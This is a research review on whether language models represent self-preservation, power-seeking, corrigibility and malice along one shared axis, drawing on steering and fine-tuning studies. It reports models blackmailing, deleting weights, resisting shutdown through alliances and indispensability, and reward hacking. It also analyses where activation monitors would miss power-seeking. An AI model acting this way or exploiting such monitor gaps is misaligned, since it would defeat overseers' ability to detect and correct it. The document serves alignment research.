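The blackmail rate can also fall because the model has stopped functioning. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, ablating one direction cut the rate from 0.67 to zero, but every run produced nonsense. Ablating random directions also brought the rate close to zero in most cases, and three of the five random directions broke the model. Gemma's small loss on MMLU makes such a complete breakdown unlikely, but a multiple-choice test needs only short answers, so it isn't a good check on whether the model stays coherent through a long task.

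### Training a model to seek power covertly

An independent researcher tested the learning claim by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character in a workplace. A second language model filtered out examples that suggested open malice. The training changed only two of the model's 64 layers. The researcher then gave the model 50 to 100 prompts in each of five areas, including oversight and shutdown. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 100 for covert power-seeking and for overt misalignment.

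| Areas | Covert power-seeking | Overt misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Without resource allocation | 56.5 | 44.8 |
| Resource allocation alone (calculated, assuming equal weights) | about 46 | about 53 |

The researcher concluded that the model had become broadly power-seeking without strong emergent misalignment, and that the two are distinct traits. The scores don't support this well. The original model scored low on both scales, so training raised both. The average emergent misalignment score of 46 out of 100 also isn't obviously low. And because the two scales have different scoring instructions, an eight-point difference between them has no clear meaning.

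Overt misalignment rose even though the training data had been filtered to remove malice, which offers some support for a common factor. If it had not risen, the filtering would have been the simplest explanation. The support is limited because the researcher trained one model once, with no control model trained on ordinary workplace advice. Some of the rise could therefore come from fine-tuning itself or from the judge's reaction to a cynical tone.

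One answer suggests that the effects of training on office politics spread to questions about the model's own survival. When the researcher asked how to convince overseers not to shut the model down, it recommended an honest self-audit, but also forming alliances and subtly making itself more indispensable. This is some evidence for the learning claim, but a model with no tendency toward self-preservation might have suggested similar tactics when asked how to avoid shutdown.

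The researcher also built a steering vector from the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. Adding it to the original model at strength 1 changed very little. At strengths 3 and 5, power-seeking rose sharply, but overt misalignment did not rise proportionally. At strength 5, some answers began in the voice of a benevolent leader and then shifted to that of a manipulator who controls what people think. These results are relevant to the causal claim, but the vector also contains differences in wording and style because each model's activations came from its own answers.

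### Survival without malice, and harm without survival

*Consciousness Cluster* (Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer separation from evil. GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious or having feelings. After being fine-tuned to claim consciousness, it acquired preferences that were not in the training data. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) lists them as dislike of having its reasoning monitored, sadness about shutdown, a desire for lasting memory and autonomy, and claims to moral consideration. The models remained "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks. The shift was smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

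This result supports part of the learning claim, since training on one idea produced attitudes related to self-preservation, autonomy and oversight together. But it counts against the version of the claim in which evil has to accompany those attitudes. The preferences are fairly mild, since a model can be sad about shutdown without resisting it and want autonomy without trying to gain control over people. The model might also express these preferences in conversation without acting on them. The Qwen version's activations are available, so researchers could measure whether activation along an evil direction rises even though the model stays helpful.

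*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. The researchers extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models by contrasting descriptions of physical, social and other kinds of pain with those of fear, anger, harmless sensations and neutral events. They gave steered and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models a choice of buttons. The models chose to delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% for unsteered models, even when the button offered nothing in return.

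General confusion is unlikely to explain this. The steered 32-billion-parameter model answered 69% of factual questions correctly, compared with 68.5% without steering. When it had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Random vectors of the same length and a fear vector had much smaller effects.

The same intervention made the models more willing to harm others and less protective of themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest causal claim, because a single rogue-AI axis should raise harm and self-preservation together. But a model may normally refuse to delete its own weights because deletion is destructive, rather than to preserve itself. Tagliabue and colleagues interpret the result as mainly a disruption of harm avoidance, which could explain all three deletions. Offering the steered model a shutdown that destroys nothing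 would be a cleaner test of self-preservation.

### Whether steering one disposition changes another

Most studies that steer many behaviours could test the causal claim, but they don't measure how steering one behaviour affects the others. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found power-seeking among the most steerable. It scored answers only for the behaviour being steered, using instructions specific to that behaviour, so its results can't show whether the power-seeking vector also made the model more deceptive or manipulative. Scoring the same answers for all 50 behaviours would show this without any new steering. Researchers would first need to exclude incoherent answers, because average coherence was only 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under ordinary prompting.

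Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at a time, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, including evil. They checked whether both traits still appeared in the answers. In some pairs the traits suppressed each other, but never when the model already showed one of them by default. The experiment measures interference between two vectors rather than spillover, in which one vector produces a trait it wasn't built for.

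In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built steering vectors for five behavioural traits of AI agents in Qwen 3.5-35B and concluded that they control one agency axis rather than five separate traits.

This is evidence that several agentic traits share a causal component, and a model with more agency may also be harder to correct. But an axis for agency isn't necessarily an axis for going rogue, since a model that acts without asking permission may only be trying to finish its task. The result fits two explanations equally well: a single axis for all five dispositions, or a low-dimensional subspace with separate axes for agency and malice.

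*OPIUM* (2026) comes closer to connecting survival with harm. It uses corrigibility and survival vectors from Panickssery and colleagues' questionnaires and reports that both have strong side effects on safety, measured with 320 harmful requests. This supports a causal link between these dispositions and refusal, but the link need not involve a rogue persona.

Steering a model to accept shutdown, then measuring how often it refuses harmful requests, can distinguish two explanations. If one rogue-AI axis connects survival and harm, the model should refuse more often. If the vectors represent general compliance, it should refuse less often, because compliance would lead it to consent to both shutdown and the harmful requests. The second explanation is plausible because many questions in the survival questionnaire are about whether the model consents to something. Anyone running this test would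 also need to check the vector's sign, because *OPIUM* describes survival instinct as resistance to shutdown, the reverse of the Llama 2 convention.

### Survival and power in emergently misaligned models

If fine-tuning on bad advice moved a model along a single axis for all five dispositions, the model should also resist shutdown and seek power more often. The larger studies of such models mostly report either an overall misalignment rate or categories that leave out shutdown, so they give no useful rate for testing this prediction. Wang and colleagues' findings on desire for control and sabotage of oversight suggest that the effect spreads somewhat to power-seeking and resistance to correction, but their study didn't test whether the models try to keep themselves running.

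Models' self-descriptions also don't show whether survival and power-seeking separate from evil. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), misaligned versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves on six dimensions of alignment. The version fine-tuned on trivia gave itself average misalignment scores between 0.56 and 0.89, with the lowest on good versus evil, compared with an average of 0.04 for the original models. A model that calls itself unhelpful or evil might still be indifferent to deletion, so researchers would have to ask about shutdown directly. The existing survival and corrigibility questionnaires would be an easy way to start.

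### Why different behaviour doesn't prove separate representations

Suppose one number $z$ controls both power-seeking and open malice in a model. The model gives power-seeking answers when $z$ is above 1, and malicious answers only when $z$ is above 3. Fine-tuning that moves $z$ from 0 to 2 would then produce a power-seeking model with no visible malice. So even if the covert power-seeking experiment had shown a perfect separation in behaviour, the two traits could still share a representation.

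Scoring instructions can also create a separation. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) scores power-seeking "regardless of whether the motivation is presented as beneficial or altruistic". Wang and colleagues count a wish for power as misaligned only when the answer is malicious or illegal. If a model said it would centralise world government to end poverty, the answer would score high for power-seeking under the first definition and count as aligned under the second, regardless of the model's activations.

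Models may also hide one disposition more than another. Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues (2026) discuss the possibility that safety training teaches models to deny wanting to survive in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They therefore study decisions about replacement in which the model has a stake in the outcome. The bias towards keeping the existing model persisted even when keeping it was an explicit security risk. The same internal disposition could underlie both self-preservation and malice in a model that has learned to deny only one of them. If Gemma's new answers are more than simple agreement, its jump from 11.4% to 61.4% after researchers ablated its refusal direction shows how much such suppression could matter.

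A crossed pattern is better evidence. Suppose version A of a model shows more concern for survival than version B, but B shows more malice. If both traits rise with the same number $z$, the first difference requires $z_A > z_B$ and the second requires $z_B > z_A$. These can't both be true, so one number can't explain the behaviour of both versions. The argument assumes that training didn't change how $z$ affects the answers, for instance by teaching one version to deny wanting to survive.

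Researchers could look for this pattern in GPT-4.1, since they have already made one version that claims consciousness and others that are emergently misaligned. The version that claims consciousness expresses sadness about shutdown but remains helpful. If a misaligned version answered the same questions more maliciously but with less concern about shutdown, that would be good evidence against a single axis. Researchers would still need to check for learned denial, and they couldn't measure the angles between directions because GPT-4.1's activations aren't public. Repeating the comparison in an open model would let them test the geometric and causal claims too.

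## What the shared component represents

The misalignment directions from several kinds of harmful training overlap at least partly, and behavioural evidence hints that self-preservation and power-seeking may share something with them. There are four main candidates for what the shared component represents. It could be a rogue or villainous character. It could be distance from the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a model to play by default, regardless of which character replaces it. It could be a general judgement of good and bad that many kinds of behaviour would use. Or it could be the loss of safety training, with no new character involved.

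These interpretations lead to different predictions. In the table, the first two prediction columns show how active the shared component should be, and the last shows what steering with it should do.

| Interpretation | A kind character who isn't the Assistant | Harmless fine-tuning that undoes some safety training | Steering a kind and an evil character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villainous character | Low | Little change | Both become more evil |
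| Departure from the Assistant | High | Little change if the model stays in character | Both become less like the Assistant |
| Judgement of good and bad | Depends on what the character is judging | Little change | Each acts more on its own preferences |
| Loss of safety training | Low | High | Both comply with more harmful requests |

### A villainous character

Features for villains clearly affect emergent misalignment in other models as well as GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning and found that the fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas that users invent to get around safety training. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return misaligned models almost to normal.

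*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how training could produce this shift. Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious, subversive or sarcastic character than from a competent assistant, so training on it makes such characters more probable. Suppose a villain writes insecure code half the time and a competent assistant 5% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of a villain by ten, and odds of 1 to 1,000 become even after three examples. Real training shifts the odds in the same direction but far less efficiently, since thousands of insecure examples can leave most of a model's answers aligned.

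Training a model on documents about villains doesn't seem to be enough to misalign it. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the human-written documents that their method had linked to misalignment, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same content did cause misalignment, even in other models. One explanation is that a model learns about villains from the documents but learns to respond like one from answers written in a villain's manner. Vetter and colleagues conclude only that the structure of the responses or their machine-generated phrasing matters.

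A villain persona poorly explains what Weckauff and colleagues call "inverted-persona" models, which behave badly but describe themselves as aligned. A villain might lie about being aligned, but separate directions for behaviour and self-assessment would explain the mismatch without a lie. A villain persona also doesn't explain the version of GPT-4.1 that expressed sadness about shutdown after it was trained to claim consciousness, since that model remained helpful.

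### Departure from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that three open models can play in *The Assistant Axis*. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. They used another language model to discard answers that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

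To find how the characters differ, the researchers subtracted the mean of all the role vectors, which removes what the characters have in common, and computed the principal components. In all three models, the first component ran from evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end to fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The default Assistant lay 3% of the component's range from the evaluator end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the range from either end.

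The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average activation over the roles that the model fully played. At the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71.

The roles farthest from the Assistant on the first component aren't especially villainous. In Gemma they are the bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet and romantic, and in Llama the ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant. The traits most opposed to the Assistant Axis include enigmatic, dramatic and subversive. Of these three, only subversive suggests a rogue AI.

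Steering models away from the Assistant also produces behavior that isn't villainous. When Lu, Gallagher and colleagues told Qwen to play an economist and steered it this way, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under stronger steering, Gemma and Llama adopted a mystical, theatrical style. Models with emergent misalignment, by contrast, usually keep the Assistant's habit of answering questions with practical advice, but the advice is harmful.

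Distance from the Assistant still affects safety. In one experiment, a model answered an unrelated question in some role and then received a harmful request. Its position on the axis during the first answer correlated with how often its second answer was harmful (0.39 to 0.52), accounting for 15% to 27% of the variance. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although they were at a similar distance from the Assistant, and models near the Assistant end very rarely gave any. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible, but which traits appear depends on the character that replaces it.

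They also tested whether keeping the model near the Assistant prevents harm. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation only if its reading on the axis $v$ falls below a minimum $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\,0)$$

If the minimum is 3 and the reading is 1, capping adds $2v$. If the reading is 4, it changes nothing. On prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona, capping several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four capability tests. This shows that many harmful personas depend on leaving the Assistant region, but not that those personas are the same.

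The closest thing to a rogue character in the study is at one end of Qwen's third component, which has hackers, spies, saboteurs, smugglers and robots at that end and caregivers, counsellors and healers at the other. Principal components are perpendicular, so this contrast is separate from the first component. It may be peculiar to Qwen, since Llama's third component groups robots with mathematicians and examiners. The researchers also mark their labels for these components as uncertain.

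### A general judgement of good and bad

A model's judgement of good and bad could be fixed or could depend on the character it is playing. If it is fixed, cruelty would count as bad whoever is speaking, and the five directions could overlap because most people consider all five dispositions bad in an AI. If it depends on the character, it would represent what the current character favours, so the same act could score low for the Assistant and high for a sadist.

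In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a relative judgement. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into a preference score for each task, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the score from the activation. The formula's weights form the preference vector. In Gemma-3-27B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the scores of new tasks.

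The researchers then gave Gemma harmful and harmless responses to read as its own. Under the Assistant persona, the harmful responses scored 4.5 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When the prompt told Gemma to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, they scored 1.2 points higher. Scores from a formula fitted to a separate model's representation of the same text did not reverse, so the wording of the prompt probably isn't the whole explanation. In the second model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap narrowed but didn't reverse.

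#### How one direction can serve many characters

Suppose character $p$ assigns the value $u_p(x)$ to task $x$, and the model stores this value along the direction $v$:

$$h_x = r_x + u_p(x)\,v$$

Here $r_x$ is everything else the model represents about the task. Later layers select the task with the larger amount of $v$. The character determines how much of $v$ each task gets, but $v$ is the same direction for every character.

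For example, suppose the Assistant values a diet plan at 1 and a bribery scheme at −2, while Kross values them at −2 and 1. Adding $4v$ to the diet plan raises its value for Kross from −2 to 2, above the 1 he assigns to bribery, so he chooses the diet plan. This matches Gilg and colleagues' finding that steering on a helpful task made even the evil persona choose it. Across six personas, reversing which task was steered up and which was steered down changed the probability of choosing a given task from about 5% to 95%.

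Steering a whole conversation has a different effect, because there is no single task to favour. The vector raised the evil persona's average evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, on a scale whose minimum is 1. Under the Assistant persona, evilness stayed at 1.02 at every steering strength. This pattern suggests that the vector strengthens whatever the current character already favours. A villain direction or simple distance from the Assistant would probably not produce it.

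The Assistant did become less safe, however. At a stronger setting, the vector raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and some of its answers included working ransomware. The evilness ratings therefore captured only part of the harm. Weaker refusals may also explain part of the increase in the evil persona's ratings. Gilg and colleagues used questions with nothing harmful to refuse, but in their sample conversation the unsteered model refused to play the evil role and talked about empathy instead.

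#### Whether it could explain the overlap between directions

The preference vector could make some of the five directions overlap, depending on how researchers built them. Panickssery and colleagues' questionnaires pair an answer the Assistant favours with one it doesn't, while the Assistant's character stays the same. If Llama 2 favours accepting both correction and shutdown, the vectors for these two behaviours will both contain a preference component, which would make them similar even if neither represented a rogue character.

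The evil-persona vector should contain less of the preference component. A malicious character favours its malicious answer just as a benign character favours its benign one, so much of that component should cancel when researchers subtract one set of activations from the other. Measuring the cosine similarity between each of the five directions and a preference vector from the same model would test both predictions.

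The evidence is weaker for characters created by fine-tuning, the case closest to emergent misalignment. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the Assistant's preference vector had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's vector had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's. In a smaller Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, the correlation was 0.25, even though the malicious version's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the original model's.

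These models also store preferences in other directions, since removing the vector from Gemma left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged. Steering with the vector changed the probability of choosing a task by 0.94 in Gemma but only 0.06 in Qwen-3.5-122B. At least one model can use the same evaluative direction for many characters, but this may not be true of larger models.

### Loss of safety training

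*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as the erosion of alignment, and this last interpretation requires no character or judgement. In this view, narrow harmful training weakens or overwrites a fairly small set of structures inside the model that support its good behaviour. Several dispositions could then strengthen together because the same structures had suppressed them all.

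Drake and Eberstadt tested this account against the persona account in Qwen2.5-32B. They subtracted the activations of the base model, which has had no assistant training, from those of the instruction-tuned model to get an alignment axis. They then compared each fine-tune's shift in activations with this axis and with their emergent-misalignment direction. A cosine of −1 with the alignment axis means that the fine-tune moved straight back towards the base model.

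All four fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned model (on secure or insecure code, with LoRA or full fine-tuning) moved it back towards the base model, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80. Only LoRA on insecure code also moved it towards the misaligned persona, with a cosine of +0.11, while LoRA on secure code gave about zero. The two axes were nearly perpendicular, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.04 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.06 in the base model.

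Full fine-tuning on insecure code therefore moved the model about as far back towards the base model as LoRA did, relative to the total shift, but produced almost no misaligned answers. This is good evidence that a general return towards the base model isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment. The movement that accompanied misalignment, with a cosine of 0.11, accounts for only 1.2% of the shift's squared length, while the return towards the base model accounts for 56% to 64%.

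Results from the base model also suggest that losing safety training isn't enough to explain the misalignment. The base model never had safety training, yet after full fine-tuning on good medical advice it gave misaligned answers only 0.88% of the time, compared with 21.25% after bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o became about as misaligned without refusal training as with it supports the same conclusion.

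The geometric test has some weaknesses. The alignment axis includes everything that assistant training changed, such as tone and format, so a small loss of safety could go unnoticed. Drake and Eberstadt also trained on plain text without the usual conversation markers, which might pull any model back towards its base version. They took the persona axis from models misaligned by LoRA on insecure code, so some movement towards it in those models was expected. The test also covered only training on code.

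Safety training clearly matters for some of the behaviour. For example, ablating the refusal direction greatly increased Gemma's survival statements. But Domingues and colleagues distinguish a weaker tendency to refuse from emergent misalignment. A loss of refusals explains why a model would tell someone how to rob a bank when asked, but not why it would suggest robbing a bank to someone who only wanted money quickly.

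### Confidence and sycophancy as a test case

Nghiem and colleagues compared the directions for seven traits and found that power-seeking groups with confidence and sycophancy. Neither confidence nor sycophancy is villainous, so a shared villain persona probably doesn't explain the grouping. A manipulator might combine all three traits, since flattery and self-assurance help in gaining influence, but so might an ambitious salesman who isn't a villain.

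Departure from the Assistant explains sycophancy surprisingly well. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues describe a simulated user who told Qwen it was more than a pattern-matcher. As the conversation moved Qwen away from the Assistant, the model began to confirm the user's delusions and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers capped the activations, Qwen answered the same messages more cautiously. Departure explains confidence less well, because the consultant persona is confident but lies close to the Assistant.

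Their map of 240 traits also gives little reason to expect this group. Gemma's third trait component has "dominant" and "arrogant" at one end, which could connect confidence with power-seeking. But sycophancy might be at the other end, with "accommodating".

A general judgement of agreement could link all three traits. Gilg and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a "Valence-Assent Axis" in Qwen2.5-14B, a single direction that controls judgements of value, sentiment and truth. A sycophantic answer agrees with the user, a confident answer endorses its own claims, and a power-seeking answer approves of gaining influence. This explanation is plausible but speculative, since none of these studies measured the axis against the seven traits.

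Loss of safety training would also raise all three traits if assistant training normally discourages them. In that case, other discouraged traits, such as rudeness, should belong to the group too. The grouping may instead come from similar wording in the prompts or an assertive tone in the answers. Adding whimsical, rude and timid personas to the same comparison would help distinguish these possibilities. Whimsy should join the group if the shared component represents departure from the Assistant, and rudeness should join if it represents lost training. If only timidity falls outside the group, assertiveness is the likeliest explanation.

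The strategist, a persona that Gilg and colleagues described as consumed by influence and control, is another reason to doubt that power-seeking is mainly villainous. Among their seven personas, its preference vector was most similar to the mathematician's (cosine 0.31), and its preferences correlated most strongly with the mathematician's too. These were preferences between tasks, which aren't the same as seeking power, but the model's strategist clearly wasn't a milder version of Kross.

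### How the interpretations fit together

Several of these interpretations could be right at once. Harmful fine-tuning could weaken the Assistant character and strengthen a darker one. Vetter and colleagues found both changes, since harmful fine-tuning suppressed features for safety and the assistant's identity and strengthened those for deception and manipulation. The darker character's preferences could then guide the model's behavior through a direction that other characters also use, while refusal training would limit how much this affects the model's answers.

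If this is correct, the five directions should overlap for more than one reason. All five could include some departure from the Assistant persona, even when the model is playing a kind machine that wants to survive. The evil and emergent misalignment directions would also share a villainous component, which the self-preservation direction might lack.

Researchers could separate the two parts by removing the Assistant Axis from each direction and computing the cosines again. If two directions have cosine $c$ with each other and each has cosine $a$ with the Assistant Axis, the remaining cosine is

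$$\frac{c-a^2}{1-a^2}$$

If $c$ is 0.3 and $a$ is −0.5, the remaining cosine is only 0.07, so departure from the Assistant explains nearly all the overlap. If $a$ is −0.2 instead, the remaining cosine is 0.27, and most of the overlap must come from something else. Nadaf's persona subspace still mattered after he made it perpendicular to the assistant direction, which suggests that a villainous part would remain.

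This comparison should start with a model that hasn't had harmful fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that such training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. If so, directions measured afterward could look alike because the model no longer distinguishes a power-seeker from a sadist, even if it did before.

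## What one axis or several would mean for threat models

A threat model describes how a system could cause harm. When the harm comes from an AI agent escaping its developers' control, the threat model usually combines several dispositions: the agent keeps itself running, gains access or resources, and prevents people from correcting it. How a model represents these dispositions affects how often they occur together, even if it doesn't change how common each one is.

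Suppose self-preservation, power-seeking and resistance to correction each appear in 10% of training runs. If they all lie on one axis, the same 10% of runs produce all three. If they arise independently, 27% of runs produce at least one, but only 0.1% produce all three. In a mixed case, a common cause produces all three in 5% of runs, and separate causes produce the remaining cases.

| Structure | Runs with at least one disposition | Runs with all three |
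|---|---|---|
| One axis | 10% | 10% |
| Common cause plus separate causes | 19% | 5% |
| Independent dispositions | 27% | 0.1% |

The percentages are invented, but the trade-off is general. One axis produces fewer faulty models than separate dispositions do, but each faulty model has all three faults, rather than just one in most cases. The practical risk depends on which faults developers can detect and correct.

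### If there is one axis

The hopeful argument from one axis has three steps:

1. Whenever any of the five dispositions rises, the model's reading along the axis rises too.
2. Researchers can therefore calibrate a monitor on open malice, which is easy to produce in a laboratory, and use it to detect resistance to shutdown, which is hard to stage convincingly.
3. Lowering the reading lowers all five dispositions, so one intervention is enough.

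A single axis would also make it easier to screen training data. Anthropic used persona vectors to find training conversations that would strengthen a trait in a model, including some that another language model had missed. With a single axis, one such screen could cover power-seeking and resistance to correction as well as evil.

But one axis would also make a single training mistake more dangerous, because the mistake could strengthen dispositions that the training data didn't involve. A likely mistake is to reinforce reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as passing a test without solving the problem.

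Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The system prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. One evaluation scenario was close to resistance to correction: the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that detects misalignment. Another was close to power-seeking: the model could frame a human trader for breaking the rules so that the firm would give the AI a larger role.

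Before the same training, Jose and Stastny gave some models about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. These models gave approving answers when asked about reward hacking, but after learning to do it they became more misaligned than models that hadn't been given the documents. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models, and their average was higher on all ten components of the score. One axis would produce this pattern, but so would a strong common factor. The same language model scored every component, which could account for some of the agreement.

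A single training mistake can raise several dispositions together, but it doesn't do so in every setting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports the opposite outcome in its title.

#### Whether the failure would be overt

If these traits share one axis, that is somewhat reassuring, because a model that resists shutdown should also be openly malicious. It would, for example, advise strangers to rob banks, and someone would notice. But if malice appears only at a higher point on the axis than power-seeking, a model could seek power without showing malice.

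The failure may also depend on context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

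The trigger can look even more harmless than that. Dubiński and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip. Further training on good behaviour may not remove such triggers either. Some models trained on insecure code remained misaligned on code-like prompts even after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

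These results are compatible with one axis, since the wording of a request could determine how far the model moves along it. But they do show that checking the model once before release isn't enough, even if only one direction needs checking. A monitor that reads activations during use has an advantage because it is running when a triggering request comes in.

A model can also seem different in conversation than in agentic tests, where it carries out a task with tools. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b to follow three versions of a written constitution. None of the three models showed egregious emergent misalignment. The training was meant to improve their character, but two of them took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in an agentic test. A lack of villainous talk in conversation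 is evidently weak evidence about how a model behaves with tools.

Relying on one monitor also creates a single point of failure. If developers train a model to keep the monitor's reading low, training may lower the reading without removing the behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues cite a case in which optimising against monitors of written reasoning taught models to hide their intent.

### If there are several

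*One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, a LessWrong post, compares the worst case to whack-a-mole. In that case, a model uses different representations for writing insecure code, expressing hostility to humans and seeking power, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. Developers would have to find and suppress each one, and could never be sure they had found them all.

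The argument is more worrying if current tests mainly look for open malice. A model could then seek power for a respectable reason, or resist correction out of concern for its users, and still pass. Some behavioural evidence supports this possibility. After GPT-4.1 was trained to claim consciousness, its answers favoured autonomy and opposed monitoring, but it stayed helpful. However, the model trained for covert power-seeking also became more openly misaligned.

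The number of separate checks may still be manageable, because most accounts of losing control over an AI system depend on a few dispositions. Developers might need five or ten monitors rather than thousands, but more monitors would produce more false alarms. If each of five monitors wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and their errors are independent, together they flag 4.9%. Developers could reduce these false alarms by sending flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate check.

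Some safeguards also work regardless of what the model represents. An agent that can't reach its own weights can't copy them, whether it is malicious or merely conscientious. Requiring human approval for large purchases limits both kinds of agent. Having to address each disposition separately is therefore mainly a problem for safeguards that target particular dispositions, which is a reason not to rely on those safeguards alone.

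A single axis would not guarantee that a threat model is complete. Even if the five known dispositions shared a direction, a sixth dangerous disposition might not lie on it. Researchers would learn this only by testing that disposition, so they would still need to search for new kinds of failure.

### A common factor with specific parts

The particular danger of the mixed case is that a monitor can work well on the common part while missing what is specific to one disposition. The experiment in the one-shot post illustrates this structure. Its author made four steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each from a single example. Each vector made the model write a different kind of harmful code, such as a command that deletes every file on a server. The author used them together with a vector that suppresses refusals. That vector alone caused much less misalignment. When asked what it would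 do as ruler of the world, the steered model talked about surveillance and suppressing dissent.

The cosines between the four vectors range from 0.22 to 0.37, with a median of 0.27. Under the common-factor model, the shared part accounts for about 27% of each vector's squared length. The four vectors overlap less with a more directly malicious vector, which makes the model say it would enjoy killing all humans. Its cosines with them range from 0.08 to 0.11.

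The misaligned answers changed as the author increased the strength of one of these vectors. At low strength, they mostly expressed general malice. At high strength, the model wrote code and talked about hacking even when asked about ruling the world. The author speculates that only the general part of the vector fits such a question at low strength, whereas at high strength the vector overwhelms the context. The answers also became less coherent as the strength increased, which may explain some of the talk about hacking.

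If training works the same way, a slightly altered model would look generally malicious, while a heavily altered one might show only one specialised behaviour, so a test for general malice would be least useful on heavily altered models.

A reader of the post suggested averaging the vectors to investigate this further. With four vectors and pairwise cosines of 0.27, averaging would raise the shared part from 27% to about 60% of the squared length, because the parts specific to each vector point in different directions. If the common-factor model is right, the average should produce general malice with less focus on hacking.

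#### What a monitor would miss

Suppose training shifts a model by a distance $a$ along the direction for one disposition, and each pair of directions has cosine $c$. A monitor on the common factor registers $\sqrt{c}\,a$, while a monitor built for a different disposition registers only $ca$. If $c$ is 0.27, these readings are $0.52a$ and $0.27a$. A monitor on the evil direction with an alarm threshold of 1 would miss a shift along the power-seeking direction until it reached about 3.7.

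Screening would also change which failures are most common. Suppose 20 models out of 1,000 become dangerous through the common factor, and another five through a part specific to power-seeking. A monitor that catches 95% of the first group and 20% of the second misses one model from the first and four from the second. The second group therefore grows from a fifth of the dangerous models before screening to four fifths afterward.

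Developers could partly compensate by monitoring the common factor and then checking what remains of each direction after removing it. This would be easier than monitoring unrelated dispositions, because the common-factor monitor still catches most failures in the example. But a clean reading from it would be weak evidence that a model isn't one of the remaining power-seekers, and researchers who studied only the failures it caught would learn mostly about failures involving the common factor.

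### Whether one axis gives developers one lever

Even if all five dispositions vary together, steering a model along their common direction may not have the effect developers want. The clearest example is that adding a direction during training has a different effect from subtracting it.

Anthropic first tried subtracting persona vectors after fine-tuning had made models evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. This reversed much of the change but made the models less capable. It then tried preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. The models picked up less of the trait, with little or no loss on a general knowledge test.

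To see why this could work, suppose the training data favour a reading of 5 along the evil direction. If researchers add 4 during training, the weights need to supply only 1, and that 1 remains when they stop. If they subtract 4 instead, the weights need to supply 9.

The reversal that Drake and Eberstadt found with bad medical advice resembles the second case. Subtracting the persona direction while they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, whereas subtracting random directions of the same length gave 15.5% to 19.4%. The effect also grew with steering strength, with misalignment in the first run rising from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at a moderate strength and 51.2% at twice that strength.

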